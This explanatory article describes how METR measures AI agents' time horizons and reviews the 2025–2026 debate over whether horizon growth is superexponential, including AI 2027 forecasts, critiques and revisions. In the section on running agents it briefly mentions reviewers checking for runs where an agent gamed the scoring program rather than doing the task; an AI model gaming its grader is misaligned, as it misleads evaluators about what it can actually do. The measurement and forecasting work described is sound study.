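# Is AI agents' task length growing faster than exponentially? The evidence from 2025 and 2026

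## How a time horizon is measured and turned into a trend line

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and reported that the horizons of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Researchers and forecasters have since disagreed about whether the doubling time is shrinking and whether it will keep shrinking.

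Analysts disagree about the *doubling time*, the calendar time the record horizon takes to double. In a *steady exponential*, the doubling time is constant, so if the record goes from one hour to two in seven months, it goes from two to four in the next seven. Some analysts think the doubling time dropped once, around 2024, and has stayed roughly constant since (a *faster exponential*). Growth is *superexponential* if the doubling time keeps shrinking. All of these positions rest on the same few dozen numbers, each of which METR derives through a chain of estimates.

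### Timing people, then running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses METR's first task set, TH1, which has 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps in a developer's work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. METR wrote these so that it could measure systems as weak as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Another 97, nearly all from a collection called HCAST, take from one minute to thirty hours and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One asks for a simple fact from Wikipedia (one minute), another for a script that converts data between formats, written from examples of the conversion alone (56 minutes), and a third for custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulation thirty times faster (eight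 hours). The last seven come from RE-Bench, a collection of open-ended machine-learning research problems on which a person gets eight hours. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, TH1.1, in January 2026. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks while being timed, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. For TH1, METR used more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The *human time* of a task is the geometric mean of the durations of the successful attempts, which suits durations that differ by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, whereas their ordinary mean is two and a half. For RE-Bench, the human time is instead set at eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine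 hours.

On the longer tasks, often fewer than half the people succeed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that throwing out the failed attempts makes those tasks look shorter than they are, because the successful attempts are the quicker ones. For some tasks METR has no usable timing and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put these tasks at 29% of TH1.1.

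An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, read the results and choose its next step until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. Each agent then attempts each task, about eight times in the original study and six times under the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements. Each attempt is scored as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring program instead of doing the task.

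### Reading the horizon off a curve

For each agent METR now has a list of tasks, each with a human time and a share of successful attempts. Success falls as human time grows, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, the S-shaped function that statisticians commonly use for probabilities:

p = σ(α − β·log2 t), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. α reflects the agent's general ability, and a larger β means that success drops more steeply with each doubling of human time. The fitting procedure finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family (a group of similar tasks), so that twenty variations on one puzzle don't dominate the fit.

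METR fits each agent separately, without using its release date. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means the exponential pattern in the horizons is an empirical finding rather than something built into the fitting method.

The 50% time horizon is the human time t at which p = 1/2. Since σ(0) = 1/2, this occurs when β·log2 t = α. For 80%, the expression in brackets must equal ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 1.386/β doublings below the 50% horizon.

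For an agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and β = 0.6, α = 0.6 × log2 120, or about 4.14. The 80% horizon is 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 doublings shorter, which is 120/2^2.31, or about 24 minutes. The same curve gives the other values below.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 99% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

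The factor of five between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two series doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 and 207 days), so the choice between them matters little for the trend. The 99% horizon in the top row of the table is much less reliable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, made the same extrapolation for a model with a one-hour horizon and also got a 99% horizon of under a minute, but called the method naive. METR does not publish 99% horizons because a few broken tasks could determine the result at that level.

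A 50% prediction is an average over tasks, and on most single tasks an agent's repeated attempts tend to have the same result. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on TH1. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were unanimous, compared with the 60% or so expected if attempts were independent. So running an agent again on the same task adds little information compared with running it on a new one.

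The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and found that difficulty barely rises between about two and thirty minutes, while the rest of the range is close to linear. A tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both take up the same space on METR's chart. Their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line. The correction mainly affects agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4, and so the early part of any trend that starts in 2023.

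For agents at the other end of the range, the logistic shape means that failing short tasks can raise the measured horizon. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed the record of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about twelve hours, so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its measured horizon fell to nine hours. A steep logistic curve implies almost no chance of failing a very short task, so even a few such failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could steepen again. This affects agents in the middle of the range much less, because there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons to constrain the curve.

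### Fitting the trend

METR plots each model's time horizon against its announcement date. It draws the trend line only through models whose horizon at release was longer than that of every earlier model.

The line is an ordinary regression, but on the logarithm of the horizon. If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D days, then after d days it is h = h₀ × 2^(d/D). Taking logarithms gives

log2 h = log2 h₀ + d/D

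which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. On a logarithmic axis, where 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours are equally far apart, steady exponential growth is therefore straight, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. A faster exponential shows up as a line with a single kink, and superexponential growth as a line that bends upward throughout.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. A rough check using two models gives a similar figure. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That 3,300-fold increase is between eleven and twelve doublings in a little over six years, or one every six months or so. The straight line fits very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon, but it is fitted to only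 a dozen models.

Forecasts depend heavily on the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, at a doubling time of 218 days, horizons would grow from the 39 minutes of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, to one working month (167 hours) about 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, that date would slip by 0.6 years, whereas if the doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years.

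### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates its error bars with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the existing data. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, in the same way. It fits the curve to each new sample and calculates the horizon. For the original trend, METR did this 10,000 times and refitted the regression each time. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the results.

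So the interval reflects the limited number of families and tasks and the chance variation in single runs. It doesn't account for errors in the human times or for the choice of a logistic curve, and it doesn't measure whether the tasks resemble anyone's real work. Even so, it is wide. In its note, METR says the choice of tasks alone often makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, and it considers this the most important source of uncertainty.

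The interval has been even wider for the strongest models. On TH1, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes with an interval from 110 to 1,268, so the upper end was 4.4 times the estimate. TH1 contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, while TH1.1 has 31. When METR measured the same model on TH1.1, the estimate was 320 minutes and the interval ran from 170 to 729, so the upper end was 2.3 times the estimate.

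Passes on shorter tasks and failures on longer ones determine where the curve crosses 50%. An agent near the top of the range has failed only a few tasks that could set an upper limit, and some bootstrap samples leave out several of them. The crossing point then moves to a much longer duration because the suite has no tasks of greater length to limit it. This is why METR warns that values above sixteen hours are unreliable on TH1.1, and why its November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

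The slope of the trend is more certain than any single point on it. All the agents attempt the same tasks, so if METR happened to pick easy ones, every horizon would be too long and the line would shift up without tilting much. Kwa and colleagues rely on this argument, which is sound for errors that affect the whole range of task lengths. But an unusually easy batch of ten-hour tasks would lengthen only the newest models' horizons and make the line steeper, which could be mistaken for a recent acceleration.

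### Common misreadings

A time horizon of eight hours describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work unattended for eight hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks doesn't lengthen the horizon. An agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems has still only done one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could have split the work. In a note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main developers objected that many readers also overstate how precise the numbers are.

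The human times come from people new to the project, who are more like freelancers or new hires than experienced employees. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a few real issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code; one repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An eight-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a newcomer eight hours, which someone who knows the system might finish in an hour or less.

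METR's time horizons also describe only software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the tasks are less messy than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a mistake that cannot be undone. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. The average task scored 3.2, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

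Agents may do worse on real assignments than their measured horizons suggest. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, by October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and 35% of those that take a person four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a measured 50% horizon of about twelve hours in February 2026. The comparison is rough because the models differ and OpenAI estimated the task durations itself.

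## The claim that each doubling comes faster than the last

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems fully automate coding early in 2027 and surpass people at nearly every mental task within about a year. The group based its dates partly on METR's trend, but gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before.

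Many curves grow faster than an exponential. This one has a simple formula and the odd property that the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

### The formula

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes a fraction r less than its predecessor. The second then takes D(1 − r), the third D(1 − r)², and so on. The time needed for the first n doublings is

t = D + D(1 − r) + … + D(1 − r)^(n−1) = (D/r) × [1 − (1 − r)^n]

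Because 1 − r is less than one, (1 − r)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. All the doublings together, however many there are, take only D/r. Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − rt/D) / ln(1 − r)

If the horizon starts at H0, it has grown to H0 × 2^n by then, which is the same as

H(t) = H0 × (1 − rt/D)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − r))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows as the bracketed term shrinks. That term reaches zero at t = D/r, where the horizon becomes infinite. The formula has no sensible value after that.

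AI 2027 uses D = 4.5 months and r = 10%. The exponent is then about −6.58, and the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, as AI 2027 does, and counts 2,000 hours to a working year.

| Doublings | Horizon | Length of the latest doubling | Months elapsed if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months elapsed if every doubling takes 4.5 months |
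|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 4.1 months | 8.6 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 3 months | 18.4 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 1.7 months | 29.3 | 45 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 18 days | 39.5 | 90 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 6 days | 43.1 | 135 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the horizon has grown 7.7-fold if doubling times shrink and 6.3-fold if they stay constant, a gap of about a fifth, which is well inside METR's error bars. After two years, it has grown 150-fold and 40-fold, a difference that good measurements could detect.

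The date at which task length becomes infinite is very sensitive to r. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, the date would move from December 2028 to September 2032. At 15%, it would move to September 2027.

### What AI 2027's forecasters assumed

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that explains the scenario's dates, estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and that is efficient enough for the company to run 30 agents per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. The simpler of the supplement's two methods starts from the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes, and extends it until it is long enough for such a system.

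Their starting doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9, was a compromise. METR's data gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, and a separate coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gave 2.5 months. For what would happen to the doubling time afterwards, the two forecasters chose these probabilities:

| Growth of the horizon | Lifland | Jurkovic |
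|---|---|---|
| Exponential (doubling time constant) | 45% | 50% |
| Superexponential (each doubling takes 10% less time) | 45% | 40% |
| Subexponential (each doubling takes 10% more time) | 10% | 10% |

After 45 months, the 15-minute horizon would reach 39 hours in the subexponential case, 256 hours in the exponential case and infinity in the superexponential case.

These probabilities leave out any effect of AI on the speed of AI research. The forecasters' simulation added that effect separately in all three cases, so even the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially over calendar time. The forecasters said this explicitly only in a later edit.

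Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was ten years. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, it takes about 28 months longer to reach Lifland's figure than Jurkovic's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes less than eight months longer. Someone who accepts the shrinking schedule therefore doesn't need to know the required horizon very precisely, which partly explains why both forecasters' median from this method was 2027. Once they allowed for factors outside the model, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

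### Three reasons a trend in calendar time can bend

The AI Futures Project prefers to plot horizons not against release dates but against *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Calendar doubling time can then be split into two quantities:

calendar doubling time = (effective compute needed for one more doubling) ÷ (effective compute gained per month)

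Effective compute is measured here in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Suppose one more doubling of task length needs half an order of magnitude and companies gain a tenth of one each month. The doubling time is then five months. It falls to four if either the requirement drops to 0.4 or the monthly gain rises to 0.125. These two changes look the same on METR's chart.

If each doubling requires less progress than the last, going from one month to two takes less progress than going from one hour to two. Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential case describes this. Monthly progress can also rise, for ordinary reasons such as companies buying more chips, hiring more researchers or finding a productive new training method, or because AI systems do part of the research. Unlike buying chips, using AI for research compounds, since better systems speed up the work on their successors.

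In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland argued that investment, chip production and research staff can't keep growing at recent rates for many more years. If that growth slows before AI takes over much of the research, task length could grow more slowly too, even though each increase is getting easier to achieve.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the AI 2027 forecast that December, handles the three causes separately. A single parameter d, the *doubling difficulty growth factor*, sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling changes. If the next doubling needs τ, the one after needs dτ, then d²τ, and so on. When d = 1, growth is exponential in effective compute. When d is below 1, it is superexponential, and the total needed for an infinite horizon is τ/(1 − d). A value of 0.9 reproduces AI 2027's 10%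 rule and gives a total of 10τ. Lifland's median estimate for the new model was 0.92, which gives 12.5τ, while 0.99 would give 100τ. The model calculates the growth of effective compute from forecasts of chips, staff and AI assistance.

Kokotajlo tested how much this parameter affected his own forecast for an "automated coder", a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, which is a weaker requirement than a superhuman coder. Switching to plain exponential growth, with his other settings unchanged, moved the date from 2029 to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, roughly the pace since 2024, the date became 2030, still with plain exponential growth. He wasn't sure he should have left his other settings alone, because anyone who rejects superexponential growth also has to rethink what horizon an automated coder needs.

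At the time, he doubted that the speed-up since 2024 showed longer tasks becoming easier. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and there was no reason to expect their trends to be superexponential. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. They could not keep scaling it at that pace once it used most of their training compute, so he expected growth to slow towards its long-run rate. He still considered it plausible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the start of a rise towards infinite task length.

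The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Most of that delay came from changes unrelated to the shape of the horizon curve. Using Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI doing research before coding is fully automated. About one year came from slower growth of compute and staff, and another from counting the compute that experiments use. The last year came from changes to other parameters, mostly those governing the horizon trend.

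### The argument from infinite horizons

Kokotajlo had argued for superexponential growth in March 2025, in response to METR's original study. He thought it would be strange if an AI that almost always succeeded at tasks that take a professional ten years still failed at 160-year tasks and needed four more doublings, at about six months each, to manage them. He argued that at some point an AI should be able to do work of any length as well as people can.

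Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. The length of a task is the time a person needs to do it.
2. Developers will eventually build an AI that is better than the best people at tasks of every length.
3. That AI will succeed more than half the time however long the task is, so its 50% horizon is infinite.
4. Developers will reach that point on some finite date, with a finite amount of effective compute.
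5. An exponential curve is finite on every finite date, so at some point the horizon must grow faster than exponentially.

Kwa and colleagues make a similar point in a short passage of METR's study. They chose not to forecast from it, and one of them later explained that any such forecast would rely heavily on prior beliefs, because they could not determine from the data whether each doubling should speed up by 10% or 20%.

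The argument doesn't establish when the horizon would become infinite or what path it would take to get there. The horizon could grow at a steady rate for ten more years and turn upward only in the last few months. The argument also gives no reason by itself to expect powerful AI sooner. For someone who thinks an AI with a one-year horizon could already replace programmers, an infinite horizon isn't necessary. Lifland replies that a sudden switch from a steady exponential to infinity would be odd, so the curve probably starts to bend upward well before then.

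Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on a claim about skills to say where the trend bends. Kokotajlo reasoned that an AI that can do one-hour tasks but not ten-hour ones must lack some skill that starts to matter somewhere in between. On this view, going from one day of work to ten requires far fewer new skills than going from six minutes to an hour. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, later doublings should come faster.

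Lifland puts more weight on how widely a skill applies. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly means learning more facts and techniques, each of which helps with only a few tasks. Moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly mean getting better at planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. Those abilities help many times within every long task.

A toy model, which the group has pointed skeptics to, shows how steady improvement could produce this pattern. Suppose the quality of a person's work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. An AI's quality also rises in a straight line, starting higher because the AI knows more, but rising less steeply because it makes poorer use of extra time. The AI does better on short tasks and the person on long ones, and the lines cross at

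T = (the AI's head start) ÷ (the person's slope − the AI's slope)

If the head start and the person's slope are both 1, an AI with a slope of 0.5 matches the person up to T = 2. A slope of 0.75 raises that to T = 4, and 0.875 raises it to T = 8. Each doubling needs half as much improvement in slope as the one before. When the AI's slope reaches 1, the lines never cross and the horizon is infinite, even though the AI has not changed dramatically.

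### Can a horizon be infinite?

A reader with a physics background, commenting on the AI Futures Project's post about the new model, called superexponential trends "unphysical". He argued that an AI is a finite system, so its horizon must be finite, even if it reaches 10,000 years. He added that an AI doesn't need an infinite horizon to outdo people. A programmer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time programming does ten years of programming, so an AI that reliably does ten-year tasks already exceeds what any one person can do. He granted that some physical processes, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, do grow faster than exponentially, but said that this phase ends quickly and the total energy is finite.

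He also doubted the toy model's straight lines. In studies of how AI performance changes with more computing time, he wrote, the gains shrink and performance eventually hits a ceiling, and he expected people's performance to level off as well. He added that METR gives each agent a fixed budget for a task, so its data do not show how an agent's work improves with time.

Both sides used chess as an example. The physicist noted that chess puzzles could be rated by how long a grandmaster needs to solve them. Engines are now far better than grandmasters, yet they don't solve infinitely long puzzles. A reader of Kokotajlo's original argument proposed measuring the thinking time per move a grandmaster would need to beat the best engine. That number would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and then become infinite, even though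 the engines' strength made no such jump.

To succeed on the puzzle measure, the engine must solve the problem, while on the match measure it only has to beat the person. METR's horizon mixes the two. It measures the length of a task by human effort, but scores the agent on whether it completed the task, regardless of how often people do. The forecasters conceded in 2025 that this made an infinite horizon uncertain, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer.

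One example in the same discussion is Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove. By METR's rule, which uses the times of successful attempts, proving it is a seven-year task. But many skilled mathematicians had tried and failed, so an AI that also failed would not be worse than people at seven-year tasks. An AI could fail at most such problems, have a finite measured horizon and still be better than any person alive. In that case, step 3 of the argument is false for the horizon METR measures, even if the AI in step 2 exists.

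In his reply, Lifland imagined a team of human programmers who work 100 times faster. Suppose each attempt at a very long task has a 2% chance of success and the team can tell when it has succeeded. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, which is above even the 80% threshold. A much more capable AI would reach that threshold with a far smaller chance per attempt. He concluded that infinite horizons were more likely than not, though he wasn't certain. His argument depends on the attempts being independent and on success being easy to recognize, and long projects often meet neither condition. An early mistake in a two-year project may not show until the end, and a fast team could repeat it in every attempt.

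Kokotajlo made another argument in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's post. If an AI has a horizon of X when a company would do better to hire a person for tasks much longer than X, then exponential growth never produces an AI that beats people at tasks of every length. Anyone who expects such an AI has to model either a smooth bend in the trend or a sudden jump. He argued that because nobody knows when a jump would come, its probability should still rise fairly smoothly with time. This works as a rule for forecasting, but it gives no reason to expect the measured horizons to curve before a jump.

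### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the AI 2027 forecast after reading its code. The main objection was that infinitely many curves are "superexponential" and the forecasters had barely justified theirs. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's eleven data points. One was the forecasters' own formula, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other also accelerates but stays finite at every date. The two fitted about equally well, but for 2030 the forecasters' formula gave an infinite horizon and the other curve gave a few months.

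The AI Futures Project published a full reply late in 2025. It agreed that many curves fit the data, that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for a superexponential, and that it had explained its reasoning poorly. Even so, Lifland concluded that he should have given the superexponential more than 45%. The data played little part in this conclusion, which he reached because he now found the arguments about infinite horizons and skills stronger. After the exchange, neither side claimed that the measurements showed which curve was right.

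titotal also noticed that the starting horizon does not appear in D/r. Another critic had changed the simulation's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the forecast still peaked in 2026, although its median moved to 2035. The group replied that the length of a doubling should depend on the horizon an AI has already reached, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. The numbers bear this out. From 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes is about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the last and the one at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, the one at 15 nanoseconds takes about 16 years. The date of infinity then moves back by well over a century. This rescues the formula from absurdity. It also means that the forecast rests on a doubling time of 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, estimated from very few models.

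The most consequential error titotal found was in the part of the simulation that lets AI speed up research. When titotal ran the simulation backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2022 was only about 0.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI help, which makes no sense. The code had incorrectly filled in the values between the 2025 speed multiplier of about 1.1 and the 8.5 that Lifland expected from a superhuman coder. Lifland meant the extra speed to rise by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code made the whole multiplier rise by a constant percentage. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it therefore gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic later noted on their page that the error had made Lifland's median about nine months earlier.

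All the corrections from titotal and a second critic, plus a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve also matched past horizons better than the critique had found. The group admitted this was largely luck, because it had not checked the fit before publishing.

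titotal objected, too, to a graph the group had circulated alongside new METR results. Its caption described doublings that get 15% easier each time, where the forecast used 10%, and the simulation had not produced the curve. The group conceded this and later found a separate bug in the graph. The actual forecast had lower horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so the group argued that it had understated its case. Either way, comparisons of new models with that curve in 2025 did not test the published forecast.

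On the skills argument, titotal doubted that longer tasks become easier to add. An amateur can often do a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. No one has measured any of this directly. The group estimated that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. That agrees with the 10% rule, since shrinking the doubling time by 10% five or six times cuts it nearly in half, but both numbers came from the forecasters' judgment.

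### Lifland's position in August 2026

By the time of the AXRP interview, Lifland put about 90% probability on a superexponential in effective compute and 10% on an exponential or something slower. He allowed for a wide range of curvature, including values like 0.99 that are technically superexponential but make little practical difference. He said the original 0.9 had been a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable.

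For the newer model, he estimated how hard various jumps in horizon would be before checking what his answers implied for the parameter, then chose the value that matched them most closely. He also gave some weight to fitting past data, but had misgivings about this because his belief that the curve must eventually bend does not depend on what it has done so far. His estimates did not fit the formula well. From his experience of programming, he expected substantial bending to begin with tasks that take weeks to months, whereas the formula spreads the bending evenly from the start.

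If Lifland is right about that, METR's measurements up to 2026 provide little evidence either way. A straight line through horizons of minutes and hours would be consistent with a sharp bend at one month, so the hypothesis is hard to refute with existing data, and a faster trend among models with horizons of a few hours is poor support for it.

He did name one sign to look for. If AI systems are becoming better at sustained work, their success should fall less steeply as tasks get longer, so the β in METR's fitted curves should shrink. The example agent in the previous section had a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 0.6. If α stays the same while β falls to 0.5, its horizon becomes about five hours. At 0.4 it is 22 hours, and at 0.3 it is 240. Each equal drop in β multiplies the horizon by more than the one before. At β = 0, success would not depend on task length, so the agent would have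 no 50% horizon.

Lifland said that this flattening did not seem to be happening yet. Flattening alone would not be conclusive, because failures on very short tasks also flatten the fitted curve, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland didn't dispute this, and said forecasters would have to rely on judgment until they find a trend whose extrapolation most of them accept.

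### Revisions during 2026

The group changed its dates three times in 2026, and the curvature of the horizon trend played a smaller part each time.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In the shrinking-doublings formula, a small change in the first doubling time greatly changes when task length becomes infinite. With Lifland's d of 0.92 and constant growth in effective compute, that happens after 69 months if the first doubling takes 5.5 months, and after 50 months if it takes 4. Either a faster exponential or a superexponential would produce a shorter current doubling time, so the revision does not favor one over the other.

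*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists two weaknesses of forecasting from horizons. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

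In the simplest version of the uplift method, the gain above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. The forecasters also expected uplift to be somewhat superexponential, but this matters much less because the target is only a few doublings away. All three methods gave similar dates, and their forecasts moved only slightly earlier. The AI Futures Project also compared events with the original scenario and judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. At 75%, which it took as representative, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

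The agreement among the methods is less impressive than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for each. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, except that Lifland had seen the output of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

The largest revision came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if no one deliberately slowed development. They meant, roughly, a system good enough that a company would rather give up all its human researchers than go without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

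The group changed its mind because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This is the feedback from AI doing research, which the group had kept separate from the claim that longer tasks become easier to add. It could shorten doubling times in calendar time even if d were exactly 1.

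Others thought the revision went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with its direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He warned that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Outside forecasters therefore cannot check the estimate that the 2027 date now largely rests on.

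## What the 2025 and early 2026 measurements showed

The record 50% time horizon in METR's published measurements rose from one hour in February 2025 to about twelve hours in February 2026. The doubling time from one record to the next rose twice and then dropped sharply, whereas under superexponential growth it should have fallen each time. Several forecasters reversed their conclusions within months.

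### The records

The first four rows of the table below use estimates METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. They predate a March correction that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the later models' values are probably a little high. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction and comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Its interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

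| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 24, 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | not applied |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | not applied |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | not applied |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 24, 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | not applied |
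| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 5, 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | applied |

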